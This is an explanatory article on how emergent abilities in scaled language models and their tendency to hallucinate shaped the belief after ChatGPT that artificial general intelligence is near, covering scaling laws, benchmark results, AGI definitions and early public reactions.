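# Emergent abilities, hallucination and the belief after ChatGPT that artificial general intelligence is near

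## Language models, general intelligence and forecasts of its arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s and have often misjudged how long it would take. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the 1990s, such failed predictions had made many later researchers reluctant to make their own. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, and over the following months many researchers, forecasters and members of the public came to expect AGI sooner than they had before.

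Two features of language models recur in discussions of the belief after ChatGPT that artificial general intelligence is near. Larger models seemed to suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, which researchers call emergence. The models also made false statements fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 70% to "Canberra", 20% to "Sydney", and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. "Sydney" gets a share because people often write it there. To write, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so it will sometimes pick "Sydney".

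The model gets its probabilities from pre-training. Developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They measure progress by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. If the true token is "Canberra", the model above has a loss of 0.36 at that position. If it had given "Canberra" only 20%, the loss would have been 1.61.

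*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI tested the model by putting each task in the prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing its parameters. This method, called in-context learning, let one network attempt translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension without separate training for each.

GPT-3 was still awkward to use, because a pre-trained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to make the model do what a user asks. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had supplied for about 13,000 prompts, which is a form of instruction tuning. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some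 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

The team called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The models had the same architecture and differed only in their later training. A model could therefore become far more useful to ordinary people without any increase in scale, which matters for understanding what people were reacting to at the end of 2022.

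ChatGPT came out of the same process. OpenAI (2022) started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. Compared with GPT-3, ChatGPT had a newer base model, training for conversation, and a free web page where anyone could try it. People who first used a language model that December saw several years of progress at once.

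### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in their main experiments, needs about 2 × 10²⁰ operations for one pass through 23 billion tokens.

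Their main finding was that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grow. For compute, spent as efficiently as possible, the fitted curve was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). At one petaflop-day the formula gives a loss of 2.66. At ten it gives 2.37, or 89% as much. Put in terms of probability, the typical share that the model gives to the true next token rises from about 7% to about 9%. To halve the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million times.

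The loss cannot keep falling forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to level off, and their equations began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, though they thought that figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Later fits add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the entropy of natural text. The slope also varies between settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Within those limits the regularity is impressive, and it let companies estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

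Loss, however, is an average over all kinds of text, while people want models for particular tasks. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made the contrast between loss and performance on particular tasks the central point of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Their plainest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The loss fell smoothly over the same range.

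A model can gain an ability without a visible change in its average loss. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer of a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero. The model has mastered addition, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.000003, too little to see on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Kaplan and colleagues had already cautioned that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

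*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) separates the question of which abilities a model of a given size will have from the question of which abilities such models could ever have. Scaling laws for loss settle neither question, and a forecast of AGI needs to address both. The laws did give developers a reason to keep building. Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictable loss made large models a safer investment, even though developers could not tell what the models would do. After 2022, researchers also disputed whether the jumps in particular abilities are real or come from how they score the answers.

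### What counts as general intelligence

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often forecasting different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition depends on what machines can do for an employer, not on how they think. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) compares it with other companies' definitions.

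In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed that AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, borrowed tests from human psychometrics, and scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27 and GPT-5 (2025) at 57 out of 100. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They stressed that the score measures human-level ability and does not directly predict automation, so a system could reach 100 and still lack the specialist know-how that many jobs require.

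Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter wording, in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A related question asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey that gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A 69-year gap between such similar questions is a reason to be wary of comparing dates from different sources. Other forecasters ask only about most remote work, the jobs that a person can do from a computer, which is an easier standard to meet because it needs no robots.

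Some definitions measure something other than work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a system with vast knowledge may still score poorly. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they beat an educated adult at many tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts are open to argument, but they clearly differ between definitions.

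The same problem arose in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. On AutomationBench, which is closer to office work, 吴 gives its score as 41.4%. These three scores can be used to argue for or against AGI, depending on the definition.

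### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Forecasters usually give a single year. Someone who answers "2047" generally means that there is a 50% chance AI will reach that level by the end of 2047. The same person may think that 2035 is quite possible, and also that it may never happen.

A forecast can also give the probability that HLMI will arrive by a fixed date. The survey that gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. These figures are consistent because they are points on the same probability curve, but a headline based on the 10% figure will sound much more urgent than one based on the 50% figure.

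A single date from a survey does not show how widely the respondents disagree, and it depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose five people are asked for the year by which artificial general intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and they answer 2030, 2035, 2050, 2080 and 2150. The median, or middle answer, is 2050. It would move ten years if the middle respondent switched to 2040, even with the other four answers unchanged, but it would stay the same if the earliest answer changed from 2030 to 2027. Some surveys instead average everyone's probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can give a different date from the same respondents.

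A shorter timeline matters as evidence only when the forecast date has moved earlier. If a forecast stays at 2050, that date gets a year closer every year even if nobody learns anything. Comparisons between two surveys are reliable only to the extent that their questions and respondents are similar.

### The words "hallucination" and "emergence"

In a language model's output, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. The word earlier had a more favorable sense in image processing, where it meant adding detail to a picture to improve it. The "face hallucination" algorithm that Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published in 1999 sharpened coarse images of faces by adding detail the camera had not recorded. Researchers in machine translation later used the word for a fault, and in 2017 a Google team applied it to translations unrelated to the source sentence. By July 2021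 Meta was warning that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, by which it meant "confident statements that are not true".

The standard for judging hallucination shifted from the source text to the world. Ouyang and colleagues used the narrower sense, information absent from the text the model had been given, when they reported that InstructGPT hallucinated at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI used the wider sense when it announced ChatGPT and warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It also gave an example of improvement. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. Some computer scientists dislike the term "hallucination". Mary Shaw has objected that it treats software as a person and presents plain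 errors as quirks.

Emergence has an older and more respectable history in science, where it usually refers to properties of a whole that its parts do not have and that one could not easily work out from the parts. The standard reference is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a physicist's essay against the idea that whoever knows the fundamental laws knows everything that counts. Anderson accepted that everything obeys those laws but denied that one can start from them and reconstruct the world, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

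Anderson's opening example compares molecules of increasing size. In ammonia, the nitrogen atom passes back and forth through its triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, no one observes flipping at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws of quantum mechanics apply to all these molecules, but chemists have to ignore flipping when they describe sugar. In Anderson's account, truly sharp changes, such as phase transitions, appear only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles.

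In 2022, AI researchers began using "emergent" more specifically, for an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This usage does descend from Anderson's essay "More Is Different", whose title Kaplan and colleagues had quoted in 2020, but the essay supports talk of sudden jumps less than its title suggests. In its example, the flipping of molecules back and forth slows by stages from ammonia to sugar, and the gradual change still ends in a difference in kind.

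By the end of 2022, people had seen language models' loss fall predictably, some abilities appear unpredictably, and a chatbot discuss almost anything while sometimes getting it wrong. All of these observations might bear on AGI. Which of them shortened timelines is a separate question from whether they were good evidence that general intelligence was near, since people may move towards a correct forecast for a poor reason.

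## 2020 to 2022: abilities that appeared only in larger models

Scaling laws describe an average that improves smoothly as models grow. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper on GPT-3, contained evidence that particular abilities can improve differently. It lists the scores on every test for all eight versions of the model that OpenAI trained, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The arithmetic results were among the earliest examples of what researchers later called emergent abilities.

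### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The team ran each test in three ways. A zero-shot prompt held only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt held as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. For arithmetic the number was 50. The team drew 2,000 random problems of each kind, phrased them as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. The few-shot scores for addition, in percent, were:

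| Parameters | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 |

Models had to be larger to score above zero on longer sums. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose with each increase in model size in the table. On five-digit addition, the version with 13 billion parameters got one of 2,000 sums right, and the largest version got 9% right.

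The model probably did not memorize the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems. Many of the wrong answers also contained mistakes such as a forgotten carry, which suggests that the model was trying to calculate the answers more than recall them.

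The prompt also made a large difference. On three-digit addition, the largest version scored 34% with an instruction alone, 66% with one example and 80% with fifty. A low score with one prompt therefore does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

Most of the other tests showed fairly smooth improvement. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the eight versions scored 7, 16, 27, 32, 42, 52, 58 and 71%. The last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, accounts for 21% of the total gain on TriviaQA and 90% of the gain on three-digit addition. The largest version was thirteen times the size of the next largest, while each of the others was at most three times the size of the one below it. OpenAI had no model in between, so nobody could tell whether three-digit addition improved suddenly or steadily between those two sizes.

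### Two warnings in early 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took up Anderson's theme in a series of essays called "More Is Different for AI". In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. His four main examples came from the history of AI. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data, and faster hardware then made deep neural networks practical. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a prompt, although nobody had trained them to. The fourth example was "grokking", in which a network trained on a small mathematical dataset answers its training problems perfectly after 1,000 steps but fails nearly all new problems until about step 100,000, when its accuracy on them suddenly rises.

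Steinhardt aimed the essay at colleagues who forecast by extending trends. He argued that they should expect surprises, but gave little indication of when. He dated his four examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends were breaking more often over time. Four events are weak evidence for this, especially as the first two are changes in how a whole field worked and the last two are changes in what networks could do. He conceded in a footnote that selection and recency had probably biased the list, though he offered to bet on further transitions. A reader of *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* on the forum LessWrong objected that Steinhardt had no evidence that philosophical reasoning predicts such breaks better than empirical trends do. Steinhardt replied that he would give the two about equal weight.

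The following month Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave two more examples alongside GPT-3's arithmetic. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The other was programming. When a Google model doubled in size, the share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This jump is much weaker, since the larger model still failed most of the time.

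They also described a kind of surprise that can come from a single model, with no comparison between sizes. People can type anything into a language model, so its developers may not know what it can do until somebody tries. The researchers thought this problem grows with scale, because it is harder to work out everything a larger model can do. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs. An ability discovered this way may have been in the model since training.

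### The definition of 2022

These early examples came from a handful of tests. In June 2022, 450 researchers released a much larger collection of 204 tasks, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench). According to Quanta Magazine, larger models did predictably better on most tasks. On others, scores stayed near zero over a range of model sizes and then jumped, which the organizers called "breakthrough" behavior.

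The same month, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern its lasting name. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. Wei, Tay and colleagues compared this change to a phase transition.

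"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a survey by sixteen researchers, most of them at Google. It gathers published results from several families of models, each consisting of similar networks trained at different sizes. The main families were OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. LaMDA covered the widest range, from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. PaLM had only three sizes, but training the largest, with 540 billion parameters, took about eight times as much compute as training GPT-3.

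Comparing model families requires a common measure of scale, and Wei and colleagues used training compute for the horizontal axis of their graphs. The number of parameters can be misleading. Chinchilla had a quarter as many as Gopher but used about the same compute because it trained on far more text. The amount of text is no better as a measure, since many developers train every model in a family on the same amount. Within most families, compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters, so either measure gives a similar curve. Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against how well each model predicted Wikipedia text, and the graphs again looked similar. They concluded that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables.

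Their main table gives the smallest model in which each ability had appeared. Five of its entries are:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
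| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. On word problems, it helped only the larger versions of LaMDA. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it was useless or harmful below some scale and helpful above it, and they included chain-of-thought prompting on that basis.

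The TruthfulQA entry is relevant to hallucination. Larger versions of GPT-3 had been more likely than smaller ones to repeat common human falsehoods, which suggested that scale made models less truthful. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance while the smaller ones did no better than guessing, which suggested the opposite.

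### How firm the thresholds were

A model can score above chance and still get most answers wrong. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, where the table places the threshold for three-digit addition, got more than nine sums in ten wrong. The thresholds are also imprecise because of the large gaps between model sizes. The version of Gopher with 280 billion parameters took 43 times as much compute as the next smaller one, which had 7 billion, and the real threshold for TruthfulQA could lie anywhere between them.

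The model size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA performed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed above chance despite being trained with less compute than either. They suggested that the reason might be PaLM's training text, which included more code and more languages. Similarly, one early study found that training on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion, but another team soon got it to work at 11 billion, and InstructGPT later did well with 1.3 billion.

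For people who believed in scale, the best example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives a score of 50%. With one worked example in the prompt, all eight versions of GPT-3 scored between 48 and 51%, even though the largest was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. OpenAI's researchers suspected the network's design, which processes text only from left to right, and proposed training a model that works in both directions. Google then built PaLM with the same left-to-right design. The version with 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, but the one with 540 billion scored above it.

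### Counting to 137

To see which kinds of tasks tend to be emergent, Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks then in BIG-bench by hand. They labeled some as smoothly improving, some as emergent and some as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. About 40 fit none of these labels because the results were too noisy or did not correlate with scale. Since "near-random" performance has no exact boundary, they labeled a task emergent only if two of them agreed. They found no clear pattern. Emergent tasks made up a high share of the tasks on analogies and on identifying word senses, but a fairly low share of those on arithmetic, the original example.

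Jason Wei, the paper's first author, then published a longer list on his website, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It has 67 entries from BIG-bench, 51 from MMLU and 7 from individual papers, plus 12 prompting or training techniques. People often cited the total to convey how common emergence was. The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, a news article from before GPT-4's release, concluded from the total that models probably had other abilities that no benchmark had yet revealed.

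The number of emergent abilities depends heavily on how one divides them up. Each MMLU subject counts separately, so high-school European history and high-school world history are two abilities. For 44 of the 51 subjects, the first model to beat chance was the Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters. The next smaller Chinchilla had 7 billion and used about one sixty-sixth of the compute. Nearly a third of the list thus rests on the difference between two models on one benchmark. A more cautious reader might count that as a single finding, that the larger Chinchilla scored much higher on MMLU than the smaller one.

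The BIG-bench entries are more varied, and 25 of the 67 first appeared in the largest PaLM model. They include spotting logical fallacies, answering physics questions and understanding fables. Even if the total is inflated, the largest model available in 2022 could do many tasks that no earlier model could.

### What the authors conceded about metrics

Wei and colleagues questioned their own evidence, writing that exact matching, which counts a long answer only when every character is correct, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". A model can improve steadily at each part of an answer and still score zero until it gets nearly all the parts right.

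They tested this on six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA, measuring the model's loss on the correct answer instead of the official score. On all six tasks the loss fell as model size increased, even among the smaller models whose official scores were no better than chance, so those models were improving in a way that the official score didn't measure.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps. On three tasks with written answers, they tried every metric that BIG-bench provided, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. Accuracy also jumped on some multiple-choice tasks, where a model does not have to produce a long string exactly. In the three they examined closely, loss fell on both the right and wrong options as the smaller models grew, and accuracy rose at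 about the scale where the two losses separated. One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict where a jump would occur. In 2023, critics made the choice of metric their main argument.

### Four claims in one word

By the end of 2022, "emergent" had several meanings. In the simplest sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nearly everything a large model can do is emergent in this sense, because a network with a handful of parameters can do almost nothing. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later defense of the idea, Wei accepts this point and mentions a suggestion that claims of emergence should state the model size below which the ability is missing.

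The word also suggests that the change is sharp, but a researcher can establish this only by testing models of closely spaced sizes between the one that lacks the ability and the one that has it. Two-digit addition was absent in the smallest GPT-3 models and perfect in the largest, but models in between scored 9, 12 and 56%.

Unpredictability is a separate property, because it depends on what forecasters know. A change can be sharp and still predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. In Wei and colleagues' sense, an ability is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. This leaves open whether another measurement would have revealed the ability in advance, and their own results on loss were a hint that one might.

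Finally, people often use "emergent" to mean that nobody trained the model to have the ability. GPT-3 learned addition by predicting text, but it learned trivia in the same way, and trivia scores rose smoothly with model size. Some entries in the table by Wei and colleagues do not meet this condition. Developers trained some models specifically to follow instructions and others to write out the steps of an eight-digit sum. The surprise in those cases was that the training helped only in models above a certain size.

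An ability that nobody trained for shows that predicting text can teach a model more than one might expect, which is evidence about how general the method is. Whether such abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably matters more to someone forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, or worried that a dangerous ability will appear without warning.

### From emergent abilities to near AGI

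It is easy to extrapolate from these results to AGI. Larger models had gained abilities that nobody foresaw, companies were going to build still larger ones, and those would presumably gain more abilities, until together they amounted to general intelligence. Wei and colleagues asked whether further scaling would produce new abilities, and thought these were most likely to appear on the dozens of BIG-bench tasks where every model still performed at chance. In *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei and Bommasani also left open what practical uses new abilities might have. Wei was bolder on his website, where he wrote that the existing cases meant "scaling further would unlock even more emergent abilities" and called the idea super exciting.

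None of these texts forecasts AGI, but others had already connected scale with general intelligence. In the influential essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) asked whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning progress that levels off or runs away. In August 2022 Aidan O'Gara shared the paper by Wei and colleagues in a LessWrong post also titled *Emergent abilities of large language models*. He had previously argued against the view that AI will one day suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence. He wrote that the paper did not resolve that debate but was strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. Wei and Tay (2022) presented the findings in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, published on Google's research blog on 10 November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Claims of emergence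 did not reach television audiences until spring 2023.

The argument depends on several premises that the results do not establish. One is that new abilities will keep appearing. Results on Word in Context and the 25 tasks first solved by the largest PaLM are reasonable evidence for this, but Wei and colleagues warned that hardware might limit further scaling, that the ability to do tasks very unlike anything in the training text might never emerge, and that an ability could appear and then stop improving before reaching a useful level.

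The argument also assumes that the abilities still to come include the ones general intelligence requires. Most of the emergent tasks of 2022 were short questions with short answers. Tasks that involved several steps, long inputs, repeated interaction or computer code are much closer to an employee's daily work, and they had some of the highest shares of flat results. Results on Word in Context had also been flat before they improved, so a flat result doesn't rule out later success, but it doesn't show which tasks will improve.

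For AGI to be near, companies must also soon have enough compute to produce the remaining abilities. Training PaLM in 2022 took about eight times as much compute as training GPT-3 in 2020. At that rate of growth, an ability that needs a thousand times PaLM's compute would arrive between six and seven years after PaLM, and one that needs a million times as much would take over thirteen years. Nobody knew whether either figure was close to right for any ability that mattered.

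The argument is weakest at the last gap. If abilities arrive unpredictably, a forecaster has a reason to be less sure of any date for AGI. Someone who had thought AGI almost impossible before 2035 should raise that probability, since the next model might bring a jump. But larger models might also go a long time without gaining the abilities AGI requires. Unpredictability therefore widens the range of plausible dates in both directions. Moving the middle of that range earlier requires some further reason to expect frequent or large jumps.

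There were reasons in 2022 to expect AGI soon, though they came mostly from abilities that improved smoothly with scale. GPT-3, given only examples in its prompt, had answered 71% of TriviaQA's questions correctly, compared with 68% for the best system trained specifically for the task. PaLM set records in the same way on three arithmetic benchmarks, as did DeepMind's Flamingo on six tests of answering questions about images. Wei and colleagues pointed out that these results were not necessarily emergent, since performance had improved predictably with scale. They described them as a shift among researchers from building a separate system for each task to using one model for many. That shift is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general" than most of the 137 emergent abilities are, and a person impressed by it could expect AGI soon without believing in sudden jumps.

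## Late 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT and its false answers

Most people first encountered a general-purpose language model by talking to ChatGPT, and few of them had heard of GPT-3's benchmark scores. OpenAI made modest claims when it announced the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and did not mention general intelligence. It said ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. The company called the release a research preview and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for users who reported its faults.

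OpenAI put plausible but incorrect answers first on its list of ChatGPT's limitations and gave three reasons why they were hard to fix. During reinforcement learning, the company had no source of truth to check answers against. When it trained the model to be more cautious, the model declined questions that it could have answered correctly. And people wrote example answers from their own knowledge, while the ideal answer depended on what the model had learned. Verbosity, another limitation on the list, affected how intelligent the chatbot seemed. It arose partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

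OpenAI's staff did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a report that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users by the end of January. ITIF (2023), an American think tank, noted that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. According to Hu (2023), no consumer application had ever grown faster than ChatGPT.

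A year after ChatGPT's release, VentureBeat (2023) reported that it had 100 million weekly users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying. The growth shows that people found the chatbot interesting or useful, but not how many of them thought AGI was near.

### Why a chat window changed opinion

Since January 2022, programmers had been able to use OpenAI's paid service to access versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, wrote in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT was "not particularly more intelligent or powerful" than those earlier versions. They gave no measurements to support this. ChatGPT did have new training for conversation, but the much larger change was in how many people tried it.

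According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, ChatGPT turned the prompt from a text to be continued into a message to be answered, although the underlying process was the same. Users could object to a poor answer in ordinary words, without first learning how to write effective prompts, and the objection became part of the text from which the model produced its next answer.

The interface also let people gather their own evidence. Anyone could ask ChatGPT about their own job or hobby and feel able to judge the reply, while a benchmark score means little to an outsider. Marcus and Davis had been devising tests of language models for years, and they were surprised to find strangers online running tests that were often more creative. ChatGPT could not reliably count to four, for example, and the two had never thought to check whether a model could count.

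Evidence of this kind is badly skewed, because people share the answers that amaze or amuse them. The same prompt can also produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Marcus and Davis thought that some journalists were dwelling on the successes, so they set up a public collection of errors. It left out the successes, which skewed it the other way, and they acknowledged that people could object to this.

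Specialists reacted strongly too, even though they knew the earlier models. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. For several of them, the real shock had come with GPT-3 in 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of his students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts, of Stanford, asked GPT-3 a few logic questions to show that it was a party trick, but had to admit to his group that it was much more.

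ChatGPT spread the shock to everyone else. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, recalled that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. At a large conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the field's last. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, came closest to describing a change of mind about AGI. In the summer of 2022, researchers in the field surveyed one another on controversial questions, such as whether scaling could solve almost any important problem. Dugan remembered a "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. "At the time, I just brushed them off," he told Quanta Magazine. "And then ChatGPT comes out."

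Others drew no such lesson. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, said that the field had not solved the problem of language, and the linguist Emily Bender called the turn to chatbots a dead end. None of the 19 interviewees gave a date for AGI. They mostly described the loss of research topics, which a chatbot can cause without being close to human intelligence. The interviews also appeared more than two years after the events, when ChatGPT's importance was already widely known.

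### False answers in public

The technology press was using the word "hallucination" two weeks before ChatGPT came out. In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and other material, and promised that it could summarize academic literature and write encyclopedia articles. Vice reported that scientists soon found it was attributing nonexistent papers to real authors. Michael Black, a director at a Max Planck Institute, said each of its answers "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Academics writing in The Conversation asked it about their own fields, and its answers used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They objected that only experts, who would not need such explanations, could check them. Meta withdrew the demo on 17 November, after three days.

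Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific text, though she gave no figures. She blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver. The contrast with ChatGPT supports her explanation, since ChatGPT also hallucinated but gained tens of millions of users. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference is disqualifying. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT as something to talk to, and had listed false answers first among its limitations.

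People noticed ChatGPT's errors at once. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* collects headlines from the first week, including one from 3 December that called the chatbot "amazing, creative, and totally wrong". By 5 December, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned answers written with ChatGPT. The excitement that winter was therefore not due to ignorance of hallucination, at least among people who read the news.

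In February 2023, Google released an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, gave a false answer. A user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, and Bard credited the telescope with the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". As Fortune (2023) explained, the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before the Webb telescope's launch. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and that day the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9%, reducing its market value by $100 billion.

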